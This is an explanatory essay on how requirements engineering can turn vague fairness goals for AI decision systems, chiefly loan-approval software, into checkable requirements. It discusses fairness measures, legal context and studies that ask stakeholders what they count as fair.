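# Turning fairness goals into checkable requirements for AI systems

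## Goals, requirements and fairness measures

Requirements engineering is the part of software development in which people work out what a system must do and write it down, so that developers know what to build and testers know what to check. Fairness is one of the harder things to write down. The brief for a bank's new loan software might contain the sentence "the lending system must treat applicants fairly", and the developers might build the system by fitting a statistical model to records of past loans. A tester can feed applications into the finished system, record which ones it approves, and compare the results for women and men or for older and younger people. But the tester would have to decide whether to compare approval rates or the share of good borrowers whom the system turns away, and how large a gap counts as a failure. A second tester could decide differently and reach the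 opposite verdict on the same system.

### Goals, requirements and the world outside the machine

The sentence in the brief expresses a goal, a statement of what people want to be true once the system is in use. These people are the stakeholders: those who set the project's aims, pay for the system, use it or are affected by it. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2018), the international standard that engineers usually cite as 29148, defines stakeholders broadly to include anyone with a "right, share, claim or interest" in the system. Under that definition, a refused applicant and the regulator are both stakeholders.

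A requirement is narrower than a goal because it states what a particular system must achieve. "Lending is fair" could be a goal for a whole banking sector, whereas "in each quarter, the system's approval rates for women and men differ by at most two percentage points" is a requirement on one system, though not necessarily a good one. *System Requirements Definition*, by Katz, Wheatcraft and Ryan, illustrates the difference with a coffee maker. The user needs the machine to stop heating the water at the chosen temperature. The engineers' requirements include a "warm" setting of 96°C, give or take two degrees, and a note of the consumer research and safety regulations behind the figure. Someone had to choose that figure because it could not be deduced from the wish for warm coffee. The two percentage points in the lending example are the same kind of choice.

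Requirements engineers also distinguish between what they want to happen in the world, what the software does, and what they assume. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, places requirements in the environment, the part of the world where people will install the machine and judge its effects. The customer for a lift wants the car to arrive at the right floor and has no particular interest in motor signals. A specification covers only the events and states that the machine and the environment share, in enough detail that a programmer can build the machine without knowing anything more about lifts. Domain assumptions, which are facts about the environment that hold whatever the machine does, link the specification to the requirements.

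Pamela Zave and Jackson made the relation between these statements the centre of "Four dark corners of requirements engineering" (1997). With $R$ for the requirement, $S$ for the specification and $E$ for the domain assumptions, Jackson writes their condition as

$$E, S \vdash R$$

If the machine behaves as specified ($S$) and the assumptions about the world ($E$) are true, the requirement ($R$) must follow. Jackson stresses that this is an entailment, so someone who knew nothing else about the world could still derive the requirement from the other two statements. A mere implication, $E \wedge S \Rightarrow R$, would be another claim about the world that someone would have to check. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, teach the condition to students as the "Zave–Jackson Validation Formula".

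Jackson's lift example illustrates this deduction. The domain assumptions are that the sensor at each floor switches on when a rising car is 8.25 inches below floor level, and that the car travels another 8 inches after the motor stops. The specification requires the machine to switch off the motor when the sensor comes on. The car therefore stops a quarter of an inch below the floor, although the machine never controls its position directly. If the brakes wear and the car travels 12 inches after the motor stops, it ends up 3.75 inches above the floor, even though the software still meets its specification.

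A lending system can fail in the same way. The requirement might be that, among applicants who would repay, the bank lends to women and men at equal rates. The specification might be that the software recommends approval at equal rates for those same applicants. Meeting the specification satisfies the requirement only under the assumption that loan officers act on the recommendations. If they overrule the software more often when the applicant is a woman, the bank's lending is unequal even though the software meets its specification, and testing the software alone would not reveal the fault.

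Sometimes no specification can meet a requirement, because the machine has no access to what the requirement depends on. Jackson gives the example of a request that a lift cancel a passenger's chosen floor if that passenger gets out early. Ordinary lift equipment cannot do this because it cannot tell one passenger from another. Similarly, a lender's records do not show which refusals were mistakes, because refused applicants never get the chance to repay.

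Jackson also advises engineers to base their descriptions on terms that people can recognise reliably in the world, and warns that everyday nouns often fall short. It is unclear, for example, whether a cancelled flight is a flight. "Applicant" is unclear in the same way, because a bank may or may not count someone who abandons the form on seeing the interest rate. If women abandon the form more often than men, the comparison of approval rates depends on whether the bank counts these people.

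### Softgoals and goal-oriented methods

Some goals have a clear test, such as whether a lift stops at the requested floor. A goal without one, such as fair lending, is called a softgoal. Requirements engineers use Herbert Simon's verb "satisfice" for meeting a softgoal well enough. *The NFR Framework in Action* has an example from banking, "maintain customer accounts with good security". People may disagree about what security means, so the developer replaces the softgoal with three more specific ones, the integrity, confidentiality and availability of the accounts, which together should satisfice it. This process is called refinement. In its last stage, operationalization, the team states what the system does or what they measure.

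Goal-oriented requirements engineering is the branch of the discipline that works this way, starting from goals and recording the refinements in a goal model, a diagram that links each goal to the sub-goals, tasks and assumptions meant to achieve it. It has three main families:

- In KAOS, analysts refine goals until a single agent (a person, a device or a program) can take responsibility for each one. They can also write the goals in formal logic.
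- In i*, analysts map the people and organisations around a system and what each depends on the others for, which brings out whose interests a design serves.
- The NFR Framework deals with non-functional requirements, that is, qualities such as security or speed. Developers treat these as softgoals and record how far each design option helps or hurts them.

### When is a requirement verifiable?

Standard 29148 lists nine characteristics of a good individual requirement, including verifiability. In *Leveraging LLMs for the Quality Assurance of Software Requirements*, Lubos, Felfernig and colleagues (2024) paraphrase this as wording that makes it possible to prove that the system fulfils the requirement or, in the best case, to measure it. Naumcheva, Ebersold and colleagues (2025), in *UOOR*, complain that the standard's only real advice on achieving verifiability is that it "is enhanced when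 the requirement is measurable". IEEE 830, a standard that 29148 replaced, had a more practical criterion. *Mitigating Risks in Software Development through Effective Requirements Engineering* (2023) applies it by having reviewers ask whether there is a finite, cost-effective test, inspection or analysis for each requirement.

In easy cases, adding a number is enough to make a requirement checkable. *The Anatomy of Requirements* (2019) contrasts requiring a system to process a query "in real time" with requiring it to answer within a millisecond. *Rapid quality assurance with Requirements Smells* (2016) uses the ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148 standard to list warning signs in requirements documents. The list includes words with no objective definition, such as "user friendly", and "fairly" belongs on it for the same reason.

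According to *The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation* (2012), however, even a vague requirement can satisfy the IEEE wording. In the lending brief, for example, the bank could appoint three managers to read fifty files and vote on whether the system treats applicants fairly. This procedure is finite and cheap, and it produces a verdict, but three other managers might vote the other way. So a requirement should count as verifiable only when a finite, *agreed* procedure can show whether the system meets it. This leaves open who must agree. *Formalizing Requirements Verification and Validation* (Carson and Noel, 2018) quotes a guide from the International Council on Systems Engineering that calls for proof "to the customer's satisfaction", and the customer for loan software is the bank rather than the loan applicant.

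*The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation* also notes that tests usually show only that a system satisfies its requirements in particular instances. If the system passes on last year's four thousand applications, the result is evidence about those applications. To extend the result to next year's applications, the bank must assume that the applicants will be similar, and this assumption belongs in $E$ with the other assumptions.

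*A Gray Literature Study on Fairness Requirements in AI-enabled Software Engineering* (Nguyen, Boufaied and de Souza Santos, 2025) defines a fairness requirement as verifiable, explicit and dependent on context. By that definition, the sentence in the bank's brief is not yet a fairness requirement.

### Verification and validation

Verification checks that the system meets the written requirement, and validation checks that the requirement expresses what people wanted. A bank might meet the two-point limit on approval rates by approving women and men at the same rate but lending the women smaller sums at higher interest. The system would pass verification, but hardly anyone who asked for fair lending would accept the result.

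"Verification" has more than one meaning in systems engineering. For a finished system, SEBoK's *Verification (glossary)*, part of an online reference work for systems engineers, summarizes verification as "the system was built right", and SEBoK's *Validation (glossary)* summarizes validation as "the right system was built". But the ISO/IEC/IEEE definition of "requirements verification" covers only the text of the requirements. Reviewers confirm that the requirements are well-formed without looking at any system, so a fairness requirement can pass this review before anyone has written code.

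### Protected characteristics and proxies

A protected characteristic is an attribute, such as sex, ethnicity or age, that decision-makers should not normally use to treat people differently. Deleting it from the data does not remove its influence, because other variables, called proxies, may carry the same information. *Towards Systematic Specification and Verification of Fairness Requirements* (Ramadan, Ruohonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2016 case in which Amazon's software left some African American neighbourhoods out of a free-delivery service, although it did not explicitly use customers' ethnicity.

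Proxies can also arise inside a system. Ramadan and colleagues describe a bank in which one component assesses the risk of money laundering and may lawfully use nationality to do so. Its risk score then goes to a second component, which sets credit limits. The second component never receives anyone's nationality, yet the score carries information about it.

### Five fairness measures

A fairness measure is a formula that compares a system's decisions or errors across groups or individuals. Here, $\hat{Y}=1$ means the system approves an application, $Y=1$ means the applicant would repay, and $A$ is the protected characteristic, with groups $a$ and $b$. The figures below are invented and cover 100 applicants in each group.

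| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 60 | 30 |
| Would repay, refused | 20 | 10 |
| Would not repay, approved | 5 | 15 |
| Would not repay, refused | 15 | 45 |

**Demographic parity** holds when the system approves the same share of each group:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=b)$$

Here the shares are 65% and 45%, so it fails. Whether the applicants would repay plays no part in the calculation.

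**Equal opportunity** is the same comparison restricted to people who would repay. Statisticians call the quantity the true positive rate:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, A=a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, A=b)$$

The system approves 60 of 80 good borrowers in group a and 30 of 40 in group b. Both approval rates are 75%, so the system satisfies the measure.

**Equalized odds** adds a second condition, that the system must also approve equal shares of those who would not repay:

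$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, A=a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, A=b) \quad \text{for } y = 0 \text{ and } y = 1$$

The additional shares that equalized odds compares are 5 of 20 and 15 of 60, both 25%, so equalized odds also holds. If the system had approved 30 of those 60 people in group b instead of 15, equal opportunity would still hold but equalized odds would not.

**Predictive parity** turns the question round and starts from the approvals. Of the people whom the system approves, the same share in each group should repay:

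$$P(Y=1 \mid \hat{Y}=1, A=a) = P(Y=1 \mid \hat{Y}=1, A=b)$$

About 92% of approved applicants in group a would repay (60 of 65), compared with 67% in group b (30 of 45), so the decisions do not satisfy this measure. The same set of decisions is therefore fair by two of these formulas and unfair by the other two. In most realistic cases, no system can satisfy all four.

**Individual fairness** compares people instead of groups. In the version that Ramadan and colleagues use, two applicants whose data are identical except for the protected characteristic must get the same decision. If $f$ is the system's decision and $x$ stands for the rest of an applicant's data, then

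$$f(x, a) = f(x, b) \quad \text{for every } x$$

This concerns pairs of applicants, so it can't be checked using the counts in the table. It is also weaker than it looks, because any system that ignores $A$ satisfies it, even one that relies on a proxy for $A$. A broader version requires similar decisions for similar applicants, so someone has to define "similar".

### From goal to test

Knowing the formulas does not tell the bank which one its brief calls for. Ramadan and colleagues describe the refinement of fairness goals into a more operational form as a problem that is still open. The work divides into eight steps, though teams should expect to go back and forth between them:

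1. Diagnose the goal, looking for the words that different readers take differently.
2. Ask stakeholders, applicants included, what they would count as fair.
3. Break the goal down in a goal model.
4. Turn fairness policies into rules about resources, such as the money available for loans.
5. Choose a fairness measure.
6. Write the requirement, naming the groups, the data and the largest acceptable gap.
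7. Test whether the system meets it.
8. Check that a system which passes the test still gives people what they asked for.

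## Why a fairness goal cannot be checked as it is first written

Ramadan and colleagues criticize a requirement, much like the one in the bank's brief, that a loan approval system "ensure that applicants are treated fairly regardless of their financial background". They call it vague and hard to verify, and a tester would struggle to work out what to check in nearly every phrase.

### The loan sentence, phrase by phrase

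"Loan approval system" could mean the software alone or the whole lending operation, including the loan officers who act on the software's recommendations. "Applicants" does not specify whom the bank must protect. If a married couple applies jointly, for instance, the tester does not know whether to count one applicant or two, or where to put them in a comparison of women and men.

"Treated fairly" is even less precise. Ramadan and colleagues mention approval rates and false positives (here, approvals of people who will not repay) as two of its possible meanings. The same decisions can satisfy one formula and fail another, as in the invented lending figures. Treatment may also include the interest rate, the size of the loan and how long the bank takes to reply.

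"Regardless of" has two readings, which need different tests. It may mean that the software must not use financial background as an input, which the tester can check by looking at the inputs. Or it may mean that results must not vary with financial background, which the tester has to check by comparing outcomes for richer and poorer applicants. A system can pass the first test and fail the second if its other inputs act as proxies for financial background.

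"Financial background" might cover income, employment history or place of residence, and Ramadan and colleagues point out that all of these can act as proxies for protected characteristics. A more basic difficulty is that the phrase, read literally, forbids a lender to consider whether someone can afford the repayments, which presumably nobody wanted. Perhaps the writer meant that the bank should not turn people away merely for having grown up poor, or use wealth as a stand-in for ethnicity. A tester who finds that people on low incomes get fewer loans can't tell whether this is a fault or the result of an ordinary credit check.

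According to Ramadan and colleagues, a well-specified fairness requirement settles at least four things:

- which people it protects;
- which protected characteristics the system should not use to tell them apart;
- which attributes the system may use even if the result is discriminatory (their example is barring blind people from the driving test);
- which notion of fairness applies.

Income is an obvious candidate for a lender's list of permitted attributes, but the engineer can't complete the list alone because it depends on lending law, such as the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Adding these items would fix much of what is wrong with the sentence, though a tester would still need data and a largest acceptable gap.

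### Four causes and their remedies

Missing detail is one of four causes of this problem, and the only one that better drafting can fix. *On Adaptive Fairness in Software Systems* (Farahani, Pasquale and colleagues, 2021) proposes a method for adjusting software while it runs as fairness requirements change. It describes such requirements as "subjective, uncertain, and variable", and each word matches one of the other three causes.

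| Cause | Term in Farahani and colleagues | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing detail | None | Someone who knows the answer writes it down |
| Disagreement between people | Subjective | The parties agree, or someone with the authority decides |
| Ignorance that lifts only after deployment | Uncertain | The team observes the system in use |
| Change in circumstances | Variable | Nothing removes it for good, so the team keeps revising |

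Farahani and colleagues use an invented online supermarket during a pandemic to illustrate subjectivity, variability and uncertainty. One of the system's original fairness requirements is that shoppers should have equal access to items. When long queues form, the supermarket gives elderly shoppers priority between 10 am and 1 pm on working days. This may seem unfair to everyone else, which illustrates subjectivity. Then stocks run low and the supermarket limits each shopper to 20 items per trip, which illustrates variability. Later, with more experience of the situation, the government wants health-related items sold without restriction. This conflicts with both earlier rules and illustrates uncertainty.

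The labels fit only loosely, because the priority hours were also a response to changed circumstances, and the government's demand looks as much like a disagreement with the supermarket as like a discovery. But the priority hours and the 20-item limit are both precise enough for anyone to test, and both still had problems. Younger shoppers could object to the priority hours however exactly the supermarket worded them, and the 20-item limit needed an unforeseen exception.

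Rewriting the goal works for a question such as how the bank should count joint applications, because somebody in the lending department probably knows the answer or can choose one without upsetting anyone. It doesn't work if the managers want equal approval rates among good borrowers while a group representing applicants wants equal approval rates overall. The bank can write either formula into the requirement so that the tester has something to check, but the people who wanted the other formula will still think the system is unfair.

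Other questions cannot be answered before launch, such as how often loan officers will overrule the software. A trial in a few branches would give an early indication, and the bank would learn the rest by monitoring the software in use. Teams should be careful, though, not to put a question in this category if they could answer it before launch. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) discusses Universal Credit, a British benefits system that added up a claimant's wages over a rolling one-month period. Someone who received £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month, and would lose benefit as a result. Human Rights Watch reported the fault after the system was in use, but Jacobs and Wallach think the developers might have anticipated it by checking whether the measured income stayed the same whatever day the period began.

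American fair-lending policy, for example, changed in 2026. In August the Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, which concern neutral-looking rules that harm a protected group more than others, as Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*. The same month, according to Volkova (2026) in *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance*, seven federal agencies withdrew 2022 guidance that encouraged lenders to offer special credit programmes to underserved communities. California legislators, by contrast, passed a bill that would let the state step up its own enforcement, as Place (2026) reported in *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement*.

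The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau also removed or narrowed three protections in Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Two organisations sued over this on 29 October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from the National Consumer Law Center, which represents them. A bank that had written a faultless requirement in 2025 would have had good reason to review it by the end of 2026, and may have to review it again if the plaintiffs win.

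### Fairness as a contested concept

Jacobs and Wallach explain why disagreements about fairness are so hard to resolve. They treat fairness as a construct, the social-science term for something researchers cannot observe directly and have to infer from things they can. Socioeconomic status is also a construct, and income measures it only roughly, since a wealthy artist can have a low income. Similarly, the gap between two groups' approval rates is one possible measurement of fairness. Every step from construct to measurement involves assumptions, and Jacobs and Wallach want people to state and test them before relying on the numbers.

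One example comes from American healthcare, where software selects patients for programmes that offer extra care. The developers wanted to find the patients with the greatest needs, and used the cost of care as the measure of need. But Black patients had had less access to care, so their care had cost less than that of equally ill white patients. Only 18% of the patients selected by one such model were Black. The model could have predicted costs perfectly and still had this fault, because the developers had substituted cost for need.

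To catch such errors, Jacobs and Wallach recommend checking whether a measurement is reliable and valid. It is reliable if similar inputs give similar results at different times. It is valid to the extent that it captures what people meant to measure and is useful for their purpose. Validity is a matter of degree, and establishing it takes argument as well as statistics. The seven aspects of validity they distinguish include content validity, which concerns whether the measurement covers everything relevant in the construct, and consequential validity, which concerns what happens when people use it. The two-point limit on the gap in approval rates has problems with both, because it leaves out interest rates and a bank could meet it by approving people who will be unable to repay.

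A further difficulty is that fairness is "essentially contested", meaning that people understand it in several ways, which depend on the context and sometimes conflict. Jacobs and Wallach's main evidence is the dispute over COMPAS, a program that American courts use to score how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica showed that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white ones. Northpointe, the company behind it, replied that a high-risk score was equally likely to be right for both groups. In the terms of the previous section, the journalists wanted equalized odds and the company was defending predictive parity.

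Both sides had a precise formula, so better drafting would not have settled the dispute. Jacobs and Wallach conclude that the two sides disagreed about values, namely whether a score should mean the same thing for everyone or whether each group should suffer comparable errors. They object to arguing about values in mathematical terms because doing so hides the choice from the people it will affect most. Such disagreements can also arise within a definition, for example over which applicants are "similar", and categories such as race and gender are themselves contested.

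Jacobs and Wallach take the practical view that people can measure fairness without agreeing on what it means, as long as they make clear which understanding they are measuring. Some traditions in social science are stricter and require a single agreed understanding of a construct before anyone can call a measurement valid. A bank can state which understanding it uses, but it must then accept that a passed test shows fairness only in that sense, and that an applicant who holds another view has no reason to be satisfied.

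### Five abstraction traps

Programmers learn to describe a component by its inputs and outputs and to ignore whatever surrounds it. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, argue that this habit, called abstraction, misleads people who work on fairness, because fairness is a property of lending or criminal justice as a whole and not of a tool within it. They describe five traps:

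- The framing trap is leaving out part of the system in which fairness has to hold. A vendor may guarantee that its risk scores keep racial disparity below a certain level, but the guarantee can fail if judges follow the scores only some of the time.
- The portability trap is reusing a solution in a setting where its assumptions don't hold. Even two court districts may have different concerns about fairness.
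- The formalism trap is treating a formula as the full meaning of fairness.
- The ripple effect trap is overlooking how software changes the behaviour of the people around it. Judges may defer to a score because it looks rigorous, and defendants may lie on the questionnaire behind it.
- The solutionism trap is assuming that the answer has to involve technology.

The formalism trap applies most directly to the loan sentence. Selbst and colleagues give three reasons why a formula cannot fully capture fairness. First, fairness can be procedural. An employer who dismisses someone because of race breaks the law, while dismissing the same person for another reason may be legal, although the outcome is identical. Second, fairness is contextual, because a society's history and culture determine which distinctions are wrong. Third, it is contestable, because legislators, courts and campaigners keep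 changing what counts as discrimination, so anyone who fixes one definition in code is taking a side.

Under the American "80% rule" for hiring, investigators look for a group whose selection rate is less than 80% of another's. In law, finding such a gap is only the first step. The employer may then show that the selection test was related to the job, and the person suing may point to an equally effective alternative that discriminates less. Many computer scientists have nevertheless treated the 80% rule as a definition of discrimination.

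Ramadan and colleagues warn that developers who leave out the four items on their list may fall into the formalism trap. They are right, but completing the list does not avoid the trap if the entry for "notion of fairness" is just a formula. Selbst and colleagues do not reject formulas, but they want designers to keep their value judgements visible so that others can revisit them, and to give people a way to contest results. A bank, for example, could give applicants a right of appeal, which adjusting the approval rates would not provide. They also recommend pilot studies, which do more to fill gaps in knowledge than to resolve disagreement, and they want designers to ask first whether to build the system at all. Their argument is conceptual and relies heavily on the example of the criminal courts, but a loan officer who can overrule the software is in much the same position as a judge.

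### What EU law leaves to the courts

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020) argue in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* that EU non-discrimination law has no definition of fairness that a bank could copy to avoid the choice. They reviewed decisions of the European Court of Justice and of national courts, and found that judges decide case by case on most of the points a tester would need settled.

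Most automated discrimination is likely to be indirect, meaning that an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. A claimant has to show that there is a harm, that it falls significantly on a protected group, and that it is disproportionate compared with others in a similar situation. The accused organisation can then dispute the link or argue that the rule is a necessary and proportionate way to pursue a legitimate aim. There is no fixed threshold. Judges use phrases such as "considerably more" and "far more", and the figures they do give don't establish a rule. In one case the court found discrimination where 80% of the people affected were women, while in another an adviser to the court suggested that 60% would probably be too few.

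Judges do not always compare the same quantities either. *Seymour-Smith* concerned a British rule that workers needed two years' employment before they could claim unfair dismissal. The court compared the shares of men and women who qualified, 77.4% and 68.9%, and considered the difference too small to amount to indirect discrimination. That gap of 8.5 percentage points is more than four times the two-point limit in the lending example. Yet the court also accepted that a smaller disparity might count if it persisted over a long period.

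Whether something is a proxy can also depend on the court. In *Jyske Finans*, a Danish case about car loans, the claimant challenged a rule that required extra identification from people from outside the EU. The European Court of Justice held that a person's country of birth does not by itself show that they belong to a particular ethnic group, so it did not accept that the rule was ethnic discrimination. A statistician might well have found a strong correlation between country of birth and ethnicity. But in a Swedish case about a language requirement for a job, the national court accepted that the requirement could disadvantage anyone who was not Swedish, though it found the requirement justified.

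Even the list of protected characteristics varies. The EU directives cover ethnicity and sex in access to goods and services, but they cover age, disability, religion and sexual orientation only at work. Many member states extend these protections in their own laws, so a bank operating in several countries may need several lists.

Wachter and colleagues call this flexibility "contextual equality" and regard it as deliberate and mostly desirable, because courts and legislators have a democratic authority that software developers lack. They also recognise that, without common standards, an organisation can choose whichever measure makes its system look best. They propose reporting a standard statistic, conditional demographic disparity, which compares groups among people who share some relevant attribute, such as applicants in the same income band. Judges would then have evidence about the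 size of a gap and would still decide whether it is illegal. However, *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) compares fairness measures with the court's case law and finds that value assumptions often remain implicit in both.

These legal rules do not stop a bank from adopting a stricter test of its own and checking every quarter whether it passes. But in the EU, passing would be evidence for a court to consider, not proof that the lending was lawful.

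### The comparison with security and usability

Engineers may find this problem familiar. "Good security" is no clearer than "fair treatment", yet requirements engineers routinely refine it into requirements they can check. Similarly, "easy to use" can become a requirement that nine out of ten first-time users complete the loan form within fifteen minutes. It is not obvious why vagueness should prevent engineers from doing the same for fairness.

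Ramadan and colleagues are optimistic about the parallel between security and fairness. They describe security work that uses a knowledge graph, a structured record of concepts and the relations between them. When someone discovers a weakness in an encryption algorithm, the graph changes and triggers updates to the security requirements and checks. The researchers hope to build something similar for fairness.

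The comparison works well for three of the four causes. Security goals also lack detail at first, attackers reveal weaknesses that nobody foresaw, and a safe algorithm can become unsafe. Other measurements require choices too. Jacobs and Wallach show that even measuring height requires deciding, for example, whether to include shoes or whether to measure a wheelchair user sitting or standing. People can usually settle such questions once they know what the measurement is for.

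The comparison between fairness and security weakens when people disagree about the goal. A bank and its customers both want to keep thieves out of the accounts, and the thieves have no right to be consulted. Applicants for a limited pool of loans, however, compete with one another, and each has a legitimate claim to be heard. More information often helps security engineers agree on what to fix, but both sides in the COMPAS dispute were looking at the same program and still disagreed about whether it was fair.

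This is a difference of degree. Security has its own conflicts of interest, as when a bank protects accounts by monitoring its staff, and a form that is easy for younger customers may be too hard for older ones. Some fairness checks are almost routine. A tester can change the sex on an application and see whether the decision changes. Few people would object to this test, although even it could conflict with a credit programme meant for a particular group. The optimistic case is also still a hypothesis, because Ramadan and colleagues present their knowledge graph as a research plan, without results to show that it works for fairness. A bank can reasonably borrow the security engineers' methods for filling in details and keeping requirements up to date, but it cannot use them to decide whose idea of fairness to apply. To decide that, it first has to find out what its stakeholders think.

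## Asking people what they count as fair

The easiest people for a bank to ask are its own managers and developers, who have little to lose from a wrong refusal. Ciatto, Matteini and colleagues, in *AI-fairness*, suggest three sets of questions for finding the other stakeholders:

- Whom does the system affect? This includes anyone who gains from it or suffers from its unfairness, directly or indirectly.
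- Who has power over it? Someone decides whether to use AI at all, and others manage, audit or regulate the system.
- Who has useful knowledge? Developers do, and so do experts in the field and the people who will work with the system.

For the loan software, the affected group includes applicants, their families, and people who never apply because they expect a refusal. Loan officers belong in two groups because they know the work and can overrule the software. Answering the questions produces a list of people, but doesn't determine how many of each to invite or how much weight to give each. Ciatto and colleagues treat the exact selection as a separate problem.

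### Ways of asking

Interviews let people give reasons in their own words, but they are slow, and an analyst has to interpret the answers before measuring anything. Judging concrete cases is easier for people who have never seen a fairness formula. For example, an interviewer might show someone two loan applications and ask whether both should get the same decision. The analyst then has to infer a principle from the answers, and more than one may fit.

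Asking people to choose between outcomes, or between measures, gives results that are easy to count, but people can only choose from what the researcher offers. A guided questionnaire takes one person through a series of linked decisions and leaves a record of them, which suits an organisation that will later have to explain its choices.

### FairBridge, a guided questionnaire

FairBridge, which Ciatto and colleagues presented in 2025, is a questionnaire of this kind for organisations that build AI systems. It works as follows:

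1. Experts in law, sociology, statistics and computer science write the questions and the permitted answers. The lawyers work through legislation one article at a time. The sociologists draw on surveys, focus groups and workshops with people at risk of discrimination.
2. The experts link the questions in a graph, with general questions before specific ones. Each answer leads to a particular next question or ends the questionnaire, and no path loops back.
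3. A "business user", the person in the organisation who is responsible for decisions about the system, starts at the first question and sees only the path that their own answers open up.
4. Developers write scripts that respond to the answers. A script can calculate a fairness measure on the organisation's data, or mark an answer as recommended or discouraged and give the reason.
5. The business user makes each decision.

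In the worked example, the first question is whether the organisation already has data and an algorithm, only data, or neither. A user who has only data uploads it, and a script lists its attributes and flags the sensitive ones. The user then picks a general notion of fairness, and another script uses that choice to suggest specific measures, such as equalized odds. Finally, the user decides which disparities need correcting.

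The bank and its applicants are most likely to disagree about which fairness notion to use, and FairBridge leaves that choice to the bank. Applicants influence it only indirectly, through whatever the experts learned from them and wrote into the questions. So FairBridge is better at helping a manager make an informed, traceable decision than at finding out what applicants think.

Nobody has yet shown that FairBridge leads to better decisions. Ciatto and colleagues gave only a simplified example and left the full software for later. Matteini, one of those colleagues, then built it for a master's thesis. *Addressing Fairness in AI Systems* reports automated tests that cover 91% of the code, feedback from focus groups that included under-represented groups, and a favourable review of the EU project behind the work. It does not report a comparison with teams working without FairBridge.

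Matteini also concedes that the method doesn't explain how to turn a legal or social requirement into a question, which is arguably the hardest part. If the experts revise the graph, a team halfway through the old version has to either finish it or start again, which is inconvenient when lending rules change as often as they did in 2026.

### What people choose

Saxena, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?*, asked 200 Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, about a loan officer with $50,000 to lend and two applicants who each wanted all of it. Each participant saw one of four pairs of repayment rates (55% and 50%, 70% and 40%, 90% and 10%, or 100% and 20%) and rated how fair it would be to give all the money to the applicant with the higher rate, to split it equally, and to divide it in proportion to the rates. With rates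 of 70% and 40%, the proportional split comes to about $31,800 and $18,200.

Participants rated the proportional split fairer than the equal one for all four pairs. They also rated it fairer than giving everything to the person with the higher repayment rate when the rates were 55% and 50% or 70% and 40%. For the two pairs with wider gaps, these ratings did not differ significantly.

In a second experiment, 1,800 other participants also learned the applicants' race. They again rated the proportional split best overall, but race affected the other ratings. For the two widest gaps, participants thought it fairer to give everything to the better payer than to split the money equally, but only when the better payer was black. Saxena and colleagues interpret this as some support for affirmative action. The result is hard to apply to loan software that must approve or refuse each applicant, because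 such software can't divide the money between applicants.

Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, tried to infer which measure of fairness people follow without asking them about the measures themselves. They recruited 100 participants on the same marketplace for each of two scenarios, predicting crime and predicting skin cancer. Each test showed ten imaginary people, their actual outcomes, and the predictions of two equally accurate algorithms. Participants picked the algorithm they considered more discriminatory. Software chose each new test based on the participant's earlier answers, so it needed at most 20 tests to identify which of four measures best fitted that person's choices.

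Demographic parity was the best match for 80% of participants in the crime scenario and 73% in the cancer scenario. Srivastava and colleagues had expected people to care about equal error rates in the first and equal accuracy in the second. Perhaps demographic parity was the easiest disparity to spot, since it doesn't require looking at actual outcomes. To check, the researchers calculated all the disparities and showed them to another small group. Demographic parity then matched 17 of 20 people for crime but only 9 of 20 for cancer. The researchers consider the finding robust, but in the cancer scenario it held for fewer than half of this group.

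Answers were more divided in interviews. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2021), in *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*, interviewed eight social workers or social-work students and four parents for about 90 minutes each. They discussed software that helps child-abuse hotline staff decide which reports to investigate. Participants considered three rules for each of five attributes, including the child's age and the family's race. They supported equalized odds in 66.7% of their answers, demographic parity in 43.3%, and leaving the attribute out of the model in 41.7%.

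Participants' reasons are more useful than the percentages. Half the participants wanted the software to ignore race. One of them feared that using race would let in racism, while another participant wanted the software to use race to counteract racism. Many supporters of equal accuracy withdrew or qualified their support when told that achieving it might require making the software less accurate for one group.

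Participants also compared 14 pairs of cases and said which child, if either, the software should prioritize. They were unanimous on only one pair, in which one allegation was more serious than the other. When two cases differed only in the child's age, six people put the younger child first and five wanted equal priority.

### Letting people pick or build the measure

Three studies by researchers at the University of Glasgow and Fujitsu also examine lending. All three used a well-known set of 1,000 German credit records and recruited participants without AI training.

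In *EARN Fairness* (EARN stands for Explain, Ask, Review and Negotiate), Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2024) explained eight fairness measures to 18 people and asked each to choose their top three. Seven ranked conditional statistical parity first, which is demographic parity among applicants who are alike in, say, employment or savings. One participant, a manager, thought it fairer to be compared with other managers. Another objected that employment and credit history depend on age, so comparing applicants who are alike in these ways could hide unfairness to young people.

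Six people chose counterfactual fairness, the narrower version of individual fairness, and five chose consistency, the broader one. (Two people ranked these equal first.) Nobody put demographic parity first.

Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025), in *I think this is fair*, also let people decide which attributes to check and how large a gap to accept. The researchers analysed answers from 26 participants, who considered attributes well beyond the legally protected characteristics and chose different fairness measures for different attributes. The limits they set on the gap varied, but were generally stricter than those in common use.

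Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) gave participants the most freedom in *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*. Eighteen people first described fairness in their own words, then turned their ideas into criteria that software could calculate. One criterion measured how often the system recognised good borrowers among foreign workers who had paid late in the past. Others concerned the process, for example that gender should have no influence on the score, or that being a foreign worker should count for less than credit history.

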